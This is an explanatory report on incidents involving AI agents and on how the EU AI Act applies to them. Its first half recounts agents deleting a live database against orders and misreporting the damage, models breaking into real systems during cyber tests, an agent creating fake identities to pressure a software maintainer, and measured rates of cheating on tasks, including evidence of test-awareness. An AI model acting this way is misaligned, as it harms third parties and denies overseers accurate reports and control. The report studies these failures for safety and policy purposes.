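In spring 2025, Anthropic put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, supplied the people who restocked the fridge. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system.

*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Claudius, an AI agent running a shop, let the shop's net worth fall from about $1,000 to under $800. Claudius found suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for dangerous ones. But it also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. At one point it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It gave employees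 a 25% discount although they were almost all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, it announced an end to the discounts, then brought them back within days.

*Project Vend: Phase two*, published that December, reported better results from a second round with newer models, improved records of stock and customers, and a second agent acting as chief executive. Weeks with a loss mostly disappeared. Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures that made the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The chief executive helped less, since it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The agent was still not hard to exploit. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by Joanna Stern, describes how reporters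 at The Wall Street Journal, where Anthropic had installed a similar machine, talked it into giving away most of its stock, including a PlayStation.

The best-known incident in which an agent caused significant damage happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but on the ninth day it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

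Lemkin's instruction was clear, but the agent still had permission to delete. Separating the databases works whether or not the model obeys. The case also doesn't fit neatly into one category. Deleting the wrong thing is an ordinary accident that people also make, but acting against an explicit order and then misreporting the damage comes close to misalignment.

Nobody knows how often such things happen. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects complaints about agents from public forums. It had 3,607 complaints, of which 622 involved destructive actions. An AI classifier rated 121 of the complaints as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and more than 1,400 as involving no real damage. The project warns that the reports are unverified. People also seldom post about agents that did their job, so the collection is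 useful for learning how agents fail but not for estimating how often they do.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents carry heightened risks because they act with less human involvement, so people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. They found that existing techniques reduce failure rates, but not by enough for many high-stakes uses. They also thought that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities that a loss of human control would require, but were improving in relevant areas. The most serious incidents on record occurred five months after the report was published.

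### Break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the escape that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own test records and reported in late July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. A fourth case emerged in August, and Anthropic analysed the incidents at length in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

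All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from a target machine. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also did not specify which systems were off limits. As is normal in this kind of test, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that customers' versions have. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

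The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into third parties' accounts after concluding that it was working on a replica of the entire internet. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

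In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated in their written reasoning. By September it had decided that it had inferred too much from this reasoning. Its researchers had gone back to points in the Mythos 5 record, edited the evidence in front of the model and let it continue. When the edits made it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident without the preceding context, and those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

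Anthropic now describes two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The evidence for recklessness seems solid because it comes from what the models did. Biased reasoning is harder to establish because it requires judging what the model would otherwise have concluded, and Anthropic says its analysis of the model's internal activity supports the idea only weakly.

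The models differed in ways that affect the remedy. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often, so a clearer statement of scope would probably have helped. The internal research model stopped as soon as it realised where it was, but it carried on attacking in most of the researchers' reruns of the episode.

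Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise in these incidents, no co-ordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. It also says the incidents would not have occurred if the test environment had been cut off from the internet as intended. But an organisation that isolates its systems still depends on that isolation holding, and the September analysis is about how the model behaves when it fails.

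### The British case

On 28 July, security staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately given the agents involved access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* counts 19 distinct instances across Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and says that the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the cyber test, knows of no harm outside it. In the most serious instance, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) reports that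 the agent also created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code.

AISI accepted part of the blame. Cyber Daily reports that the institute had set the tasks up incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution, and this pushed the models towards more transgressive attempts. The testers had also not told the models to avoid manipulating people. AISI said it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

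In October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* weakened that excuse, if it is one. AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, but the attack rate did not fall. When the researchers asked the model about such an attack separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. The model could evidently judge an attack to be wrong and still carry it out, so a safety test made up of questions about right and wrong would have missed the problem.

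Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The British case goes further than the company's own four cases because the agent set out to deceive a particular person, whereas the agents in those four damaged strangers' systems while attempting the exercise. A volunteer who maintains a small project has far less protection against such deception than a bank does.

### How often agents cheat

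Break-ins are rare, so researchers learn more about everyday behavior by counting how often agents take forbidden shortcuts, which is called reward hacking. Reward hacking is closely related to specification gaming, which is what the agent did when it disabled security updates to keep its server running.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each one cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

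| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer cannot judge a model by its developer. The spread also suggests that frequent cheating is avoidable, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have models that cheat in fewer than one run in twenty on the same tasks.

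An average over 25 scenarios can hide large differences between them. A model would score 4% if it cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated once in every 25 attempts in every scenario. A company whose work resembled the one bad scenario would see far more cheating from the first model than from the second. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this means outsiders can't check how well the scenarios resemble their own work.

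AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating cheated. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. According to CyberScoop, AISI found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and suspected that training methods were responsible. When users challenged the models afterwards, fewer than half of the answers included an admission that breaking the rules had been wrong.

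OpenAI's models cheated in about one run in eight in the earlier set of results and one in a hundred in the set from months later. The models may well have improved, but the comparison doesn't show it, because AISI used cybersecurity challenges and Gray Swan used ordinary tasks.

Agents may also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on shared problems and could see what their teammates had submitted. When they knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

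Even after an AI reviewer had caught and rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A firm that runs many agents on a shared record of past work would therefore need to remove the bad example as well as mark it as wrong. However, Vaid's agents worked under a rule that invited shortcuts, and the percentages would probably be lower under rules that did not.

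It is still debated whether a model that cheats in small ways is likely to cheat in larger ones. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that it is. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions some experimental support, an August study by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. InternetUA also reports that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. If so, they attacked a real company in an attempt to cheat on a test.

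### Criminals with agents

Governments were already counting harms from misuse. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models.

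The centre described familiar methods of attack that had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen. That is only partly reassuring, because many small organisations do not follow good practice. They have survived partly because attackers had limited time and went after richer targets, but attackers whose labour costs almost nothing can go after everyone.

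Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose about eightfold.

Many of those breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has published what share, and investigators can rarely tell from a stolen database whether a person or an agent stole it. The reports also count victims rather than attacks, so one break-in at a supplier with hundreds of customers could produce hundreds of reports. The Japanese surge and the British warning cover the same months, which makes a common cause more likely but doesn't show how much of the increase would have happened anyway.

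Misuse also differs from the test incidents in what the developer can do about it. A company can train a model to refuse an attacker and can close the attacker's account, but it can do neither when the attacker runs an open model on their own computers. This is one reason the British centre addressed its advice to potential victims.

### Why the rates disagree

Estimates of how dangerous agents are vary widely. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's July review of 141,006 test runs found three break-ins spanning six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In the British tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. When Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise that had gone wrong, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts.

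These figures measure different things. Most of the 141,006 runs presumably gave the model a puzzle it could solve, so it had little need to look elsewhere, while the task in the British tests and the simulation had no proper solution. A useful rate would count only the runs in which an agent was stuck and could reach somebody else's system, but no one has published the number of such runs. Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million records and found only the four incidents, but many of those records had nothing to do with hacking, so dividing four by 481 million would give a rate with little meaning. The British sample of 43 runs is too small for a precise estimate, and its result would fit an underlying rate anywhere between about 11% and 35%.

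Measured rates of cheating also depend on how thoroughly runs are checked. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its records from a set of hacking challenges called Cybench. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark, checked 1,518 runs individually and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes under ordinary instructions. Part of the gap arises because the second figure is a share of passes rather than of all runs. The models passed 41.5% of the time, so cheated passes made up about 15% of all runs, still some fifty times NIST's figure. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the models, the conditions and the thoroughness of the audit. NIST cautions that its counts reflect what its software detected and should not be read as absolute claims about any model.

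Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instruction, a single paragraph, cut their propensity to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more often with an anti-cheating instruction than without one.

The setting of a test can bias its results in either direction. The 2026 incidents happened in conditions that few customers will encounter: a model with its safeguards off, an order to attack something and a task that might be impossible. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It also found through testing that the cyber safeguards on a model it sells to the public would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

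On the other hand, a model may behave better in a test because it can tell that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues warned in February that this had become more common, and that dangerous capabilities might therefore go unnoticed before release. This makes the autumn's encouraging results harder to interpret. In Anthropic's simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. But they took those actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. In AISI's replay, newer Claude models also attacked less often, and more often said that they were being tested. The lower rates could mean that the newer models are safer or that they are better at recognising tests.

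### What developers choose to publish

Anthropic appears most often in this evidence partly because it searched its records, published what it found and released the full record of the Mythos 5 attack. A company that never looked would have nothing to report, so the evidence does not show that Anthropic's agents are the worst.

Most developers of AI agents publish little about safety testing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 prominent agents and found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about external testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself. Developers often publish tests of the underlying model instead, which leave out the agent's tools and permissions. The index covers only what developers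 disclose, so some may test carefully in private, though their customers have no way to know.

Companies may also disclose only part of what happened. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by the campaigner Nathan Calvin that Anthropic had written to Congress attributing the break-ins to the misconfiguration rather than to misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled it better. By then the company's own researchers had concluded that misalignment was involved, but legislators who had read only the letter would have known only the more reassuring explanation.

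METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which agents overstepped their instructions, many of them from METR's own tests. In 25 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five of those it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent in these cases effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. METR therefore concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if somebody had applied it.

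### METR's verdict on Anthropic

METR has also made the most direct attempt to judge what these tests and incidents mean for catastrophic risk. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4.6. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covered its models up to July, raised the company's rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the blog review *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted.

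Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or to its success in training the models to behave. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

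A low rating that depends on a model's limited ability will stop being valid as models improve. If good training or tight monitoring had been the main reason for the rating, Anthropic could have reused at least part of the argument for its next model. Instead, each more capable model needs a new argument, and the reviewers did not think current methods could produce one.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed, but readers cannot check some of the argument. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

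Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), an earlier study that looked inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human knowing. The agents appeared far from able to keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

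Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether good results on alignment tests reflect good behaviour or training that taught the model to do well on them. Governments that ask an independent auditor to certify an agent as safe are asking for a measurement that does not exist yet. They can, however, check whether a company's monitoring is switched on and working. Such checks are needed because failures can go unnoticed. Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap that nobody noticed for eleven months.

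## How the EU AI Act applies to agents

The EU drafted most of its AI Act before companies were selling many AI agents, and the law has no separate rules for them. The European Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient to cover agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, and it usually has an interface, which makes the whole an AI system. The rules for models and systems therefore both apply.

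The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) finds that agents meet every part of this definition. "Varying levels of autonomy" covers both an agent that asks permission for each action and one that never asks. An agent's memory counts as adaptation, and sending an email or changing a database counts as influencing an environment. Nannini and colleagues argue that lawmakers deliberately avoided naming designs such as agents so that the definition would not need rewriting whenever the technology changed.

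For a single agent, the Act can apply to the model's provider, the provider of the agent built on that model, and the deployer. One company may have more than one of these roles.

### What applies, and from when

The Act's outright bans cover every AI system. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine prohibited practices, eight of them banned since February 2025. Two are especially relevant to agents: harmful manipulation, and the exploitation of people made vulnerable by, for example, age or disability. The ban on manipulation covers techniques that distort someone's behaviour in a seriously harmful way, even if nobody intended it. If a sales agent learns by trial and error that it sells more burglar alarms when it frightens elderly customers, its provider could be breaking the law even though it never asked for this. The Commission therefore warns that providers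 may need to build in safeguards against such behaviour.

Disclosure duties followed on 2 August 2026. Lawmakers wrote them with chatbots in mind, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out how they apply to agents. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) explains that an agent that may deal with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The refund agent's email to the customer would have to make clear that an AI system wrote it for the shop. A provider that can't predict whether its agent will deal with people must design it to identify itself wherever contact is reasonably likely.

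Obvious cases are exempt, but only where the average person in the audience would have "almost no doubt left". The separate duty to mark AI-generated content covers what an agent produces for people to see or hear, but not intermediate steps, such as a plan it drafts for its own use. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and affects its safety, or because its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, which include education, employment, law enforcement and the courts. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most listed uses. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the EU adopted in June 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028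 for products.

The official reason for the delay was mainly that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. The amendments were also part of a wider political campaign to simplify EU rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others.

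Nannini and colleagues list the transparency rules and data protection law as the main rules for customer service agents. These agents become high-risk only if they contribute to decisions about credit or insurance. The shop's refund agent could therefore move money for thousands of customers without being high-risk, while a simple program that ranks CVs would be high-risk. The high-risk list reflects how much a decision can affect someone's life and rights, so it is a poor guide to how much damage an agent could do with its access.

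### Autonomy and tools in the rules for models

When a model is classed as posing systemic risk, the resulting duties fall on the company that provides it, whatever anyone builds with it. A model below the compute threshold can also be classed this way under other criteria. These include autonomy and access to tools, which the European Commission says can be decisive.

This lets the Commission apply the rules to a fairly small model that is unusually good at acting independently. It may not help when the danger comes from a system that someone else connects to the model, such as a bank's payment system.

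The Code of Practice, the voluntary document that most leading developers use to show compliance, goes into more detail. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how it applies to agents. Developers must test a model with the kind of tools and supporting software an agent would have, as well as grade its answers to questions, and try to find out the most it can do. They must consider whether the model could evade human oversight or collude with other AI systems, and how closely people will supervise it. If the risk is unacceptable, they must restrict the model or hold it back until they have added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

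The Code is less specific about what those safeguards should be. It mentions ways to identify agents, protocols for communication between agents, and tools for monitoring incidents, but leaves developers to decide which are suitable.

The summer's break-ins have raised the more basic question of whether these duties apply before a model goes on sale. In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that a provider's duties last "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On that view, the duties already cover a model that escapes during testing.

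*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute this. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. The AI Office's powers to withdraw or recall a model make most sense when people can already buy it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher in Dublin, pointed out that a company could also say it had shut down the offending model and was now using another.

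The Commission seems to have the better argument on the duty to assess risk, because the Act expressly includes risks from a model's development. Its argument for the power to recall is weaker. Reporting has already failed at least once. In May, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository, and Soares writes that OpenAI did not submit the report the Act required.

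### Hiring with an agent

Suppose a software company in Dublin sells a recruitment agent that reads applications, scores candidates, books interviews and writes to the people it rejects. A hotel chain that receives 400 applications a month buys the agent.

The Act lists systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk, so this agent fairly clearly qualifies. The software company is the provider, even though it bought access to someone else's model. From December 2027, it must manage the agent's risks throughout the agent's life, check its data for bias, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and make the agent accurate, robust and secure. Before selling the agent, the company must assess its own compliance and register the agent in an EU database, but it does not need a regulator's approval.

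The hotel chain is the deployer and has fewer duties than the provider. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to trained staff who have the authority to intervene, monitor the agent and keep its logs. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. The chain will probably also need a data protection assessment. As a private employer, it doesn't need the Act's separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights, though a city council using the same agent to hire would.

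The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, but the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published in May 2026, make it difficult for the software company to argue that its agent only does preparatory work for a human decision. According to Mayer Brown, directing a recruiter to relevant data could be preparatory, but a specific recommendation or evaluation has a "decisive role". An agent that scores people would be high-risk, while a tool that looks for discriminatory wording in a job advert would not.

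Suppose instead that the chain never bought the recruitment agent. It already pays for a general office agent that handles email, calendars and spreadsheets. A manager gives this agent access to the applications inbox and asks it for the twenty best candidates.

Whether the office agent is high-risk now depends on what its vendor wrote. Under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless the provider clearly limits its intended purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including instructions and contracts. If the vendor advertised help with "any office task", the system was high-risk from the start and the vendor has all the duties of a high-risk provider. Forbidding hiring uses in the terms of service doesn't change this if the vendor's other material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

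If the vendor did exclude hiring consistently, the hotel chain has changed the system's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It then has to document and test an agent it didn't build. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Omnibus now requires the original provider to help companies in this position by sharing technical documentation and known weaknesses and giving access for testing. But this duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers should not adapt the system for high-risk use, so the exclusion that makes the hotel chain responsible also removes its right to the vendor's help.

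| | Agent sold for hiring | Office agent sold for any task | Office agent sold with hiring excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the high-risk system | The software company | The office agent's vendor | The hotel chain |
| Deployer | The hotel chain | The hotel chain | The hotel chain |
| Vendor's high-risk duties | All of them | All of them | None, and no duty to help the chain comply |
| Main uncertainty | Whether a simpler version could be exempt | Whether the final guidelines will keep this test | Whether one manager's request changes the purpose |

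Vendors of office agents have a strong incentive to exclude every high-risk use, because otherwise they would have to comply with the rules for hiring, schools and courts all at once. If most vendors do this, the law's heaviest duties will fall on customers who use the agents for those purposes anyway and may not know that this makes them providers.

The Act sets no minimum for how much use changes a system's purpose, so a regulator could treat the manager's single request as a new purpose or as an employee breaking the vendor's rules. The question is harder if the manager only tells the agent to deal with a crowded inbox. The agent might find forty job applications there and answer them. The Act assigns responsibility according to what people intended a system to do, and nobody intended this one to handle hiring.

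It is also unclear whether the high-risk rules will apply to older agents that receive new models. Mayer Brown reports that the rules will cover systems in service before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. A vendor may replace an agent's model several times a year. A new model would seem to count as a significant change, but companies that want to stay exempt will probably argue that it doesn't.

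### Five complaints about the Act

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt wrote the most thorough critique of how the Act treats agents, covering five problems. Gardhouse and Oueslati work with The Future Society, a nonprofit that had warned in 2025 that the coming technical standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents. The critique focuses on high-risk agents that run on a model with systemic risk. The Act is strictest for these agents, so any gaps in its treatment of them are likely to be wider for other agents.

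Gardhouse and colleagues object to the Act's performance requirements of accuracy, consistency and robustness. Accuracy is easy to measure when there is a right answer, as in recognising a face. But when an agent allocates scarce housing aid, it has to weigh need, fairness and local policy, and reasonable people will disagree about the result, as they will when an agent chooses the best twenty applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness is a better measure because it concerns how behaviour holds up as conditions change, but the Act mostly describes it in terms of backups and fail-safes. These would help if a server crashed, but would be of little use against an agent that pursued its goal in a way nobody wanted.

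The Act also requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, which could prevent some of these failures. But this duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users information. It may not cover failures that arise only when an agent interacts with other systems in a customer's office.

The complaint about misuse is less convincing, at least for prompt injection. Gardhouse and colleagues say the Act's list of cyber threats concentrates on tampering with data, models and inputs, and misses attacks that combine several harmless-looking actions. But the list includes inputs designed to make a model err, and a CV with hidden instructions fits that description well. The Act also requires resilience in general terms, and the list only gives examples. The Act lacks advice on how to defend an agent that has many tools, but that is more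 a job for standards than for legislation.

One privacy worry is that an agent will carry information from one part of a person's life into another. An assistant that books a medical appointment may need to tell the clinic about a patient's health, but it shouldn't mention the patient's debts. The hotel chain's office agent could make a similar mistake if it found an old sick note while ranking a former employee who had reapplied. Under data protection law, which still governs most of this, organisations are expected to say in advance what data they will use and why. That is hard when an agent chooses which files to open as it works. The AI Act's data rules don't fill this gap because they mostly cover the data sets developers use to train and test a system.

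The Act faces two criticisms about equity. The first is that it does little to spread the benefits of agents to people with less money or skill, since its provisions on this are mostly voluntary. This is true, but it seems a lot to expect from a product safety law. The second is that its protection against unfair decisions has gaps. For example, private employers are exempt from the fundamental rights assessment. Even where the assessment is compulsory, it happens only occasionally, and an agent's behaviour may change between assessments.

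### Human oversight and Article 14

The fifth complaint concerns human oversight, the Act's main safeguard for machines that act by themselves. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something goes wrong, override or reverse its output, and use a stop button or similar procedure to halt it "in a safe state".

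Gardhouse and colleagues call these assumptions naive. A person can't follow an agent that works much faster than people do, especially one that creates other agents. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has predicted what should trigger it, and some actions leave no safe state to return to.

But Article 14 is flexible. Oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context, and the people overseeing it need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a person doesn't have to approve or even watch every step. The recruitment agent could meet the requirement fairly easily. Its provider could make the agent hold every rejection until a recruiter releases it. If the recruiter pressed stop, the applications would wait in a queue, and nobody would lose a job offer in the meantime.

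The criticism is stronger when a high-risk agent's actions take effect immediately. The high-risk list also includes managing part of an electricity grid, where stopping an agent halfway through switching power between lines might be more dangerous than letting it finish. A provider could build a procedure for stopping the agent safely, but an ordinary stop button wouldn't be enough.

Automation bias is a problem even for the recruitment agent, and the Act only requires providers to help overseers stay aware of it.

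Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that deployers don't have to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. This seems too strong. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the system's instructions for use and to assign competent people to oversee it. It also lets them organise their own resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which suggests that they have to implement those measures. If the instructions tell the hotel chain to review each rejection and it doesn't, it is probably breaking the law. But this protection is weak because it depends so much on what the provider chooses to put in the instructions.

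The Act also bars providers from selling an agent for a high-risk purpose if they can't make it meet the human oversight requirements of Article 14. Nannini and colleagues similarly conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour changes after release in ways that no one can trace. The law is therefore strict about the agents that most worry its critics, but whether those agents stay off the market will depend on enforcement.

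### Products that change after sale

Gardhouse and colleagues draw three lessons from the Act for lawmakers in the EU and elsewhere. The first concerns the Act's focus on artifacts, meaning separate models and systems whose risks someone can establish in advance. An agent's tools and permissions, however, can change within hours. If the shop gave its refund agent access to every customer's bank details, the agent would become much more dangerous, but its legal category would stay the same.

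California and New York impose their strictest duties on large developers, which avoids some of the trouble of sorting systems into categories. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this misses small companies, which can also build capable agents. They would prefer regulators to look at the environment in which an agent works, and to make more use of contract law, tort law and financial regulation.

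Sorting uses of AI into the Act's risk categories is hard even without agents. In a 2023 study, experts examined 106 uses and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. The study predates the Act's final text and the Commission's guidelines, so the share may now be lower.

Responsibility for an agent is also split among several parties. The model's provider doesn't know which tools the agent will have, the agent's provider can't see inside the model, and the deployer may understand neither. The agent's provider and the deployer each rely on information from the party before them. A model provider must give its customers a "good understanding" of what its model can and can't do, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that a few general warnings might meet this duty. The Act gives customers little means to demand more.

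An outside calendar or background-check service may be essential to the recruitment agent, but if it is neither a model nor an AI system, the Act gives its maker no duties comparable to a provider's. The agent's provider must have a written agreement with suppliers whose tools it builds into the agent. That should work for a background-check firm the provider has chosen, but not for a website the agent finds by itself during a search.

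Companies must give the authorities most of the required information before or around the time of sale, and it may be out of date once an agent has new tools and new tasks. They must report serious incidents later, but only if they can establish a causal link to the AI, which can be difficult when a model, three tools and a customer's settings all played a part. This weakness in monitoring applies more to the rules for systems, because the Code of Practice requires model providers to keep monitoring after release.

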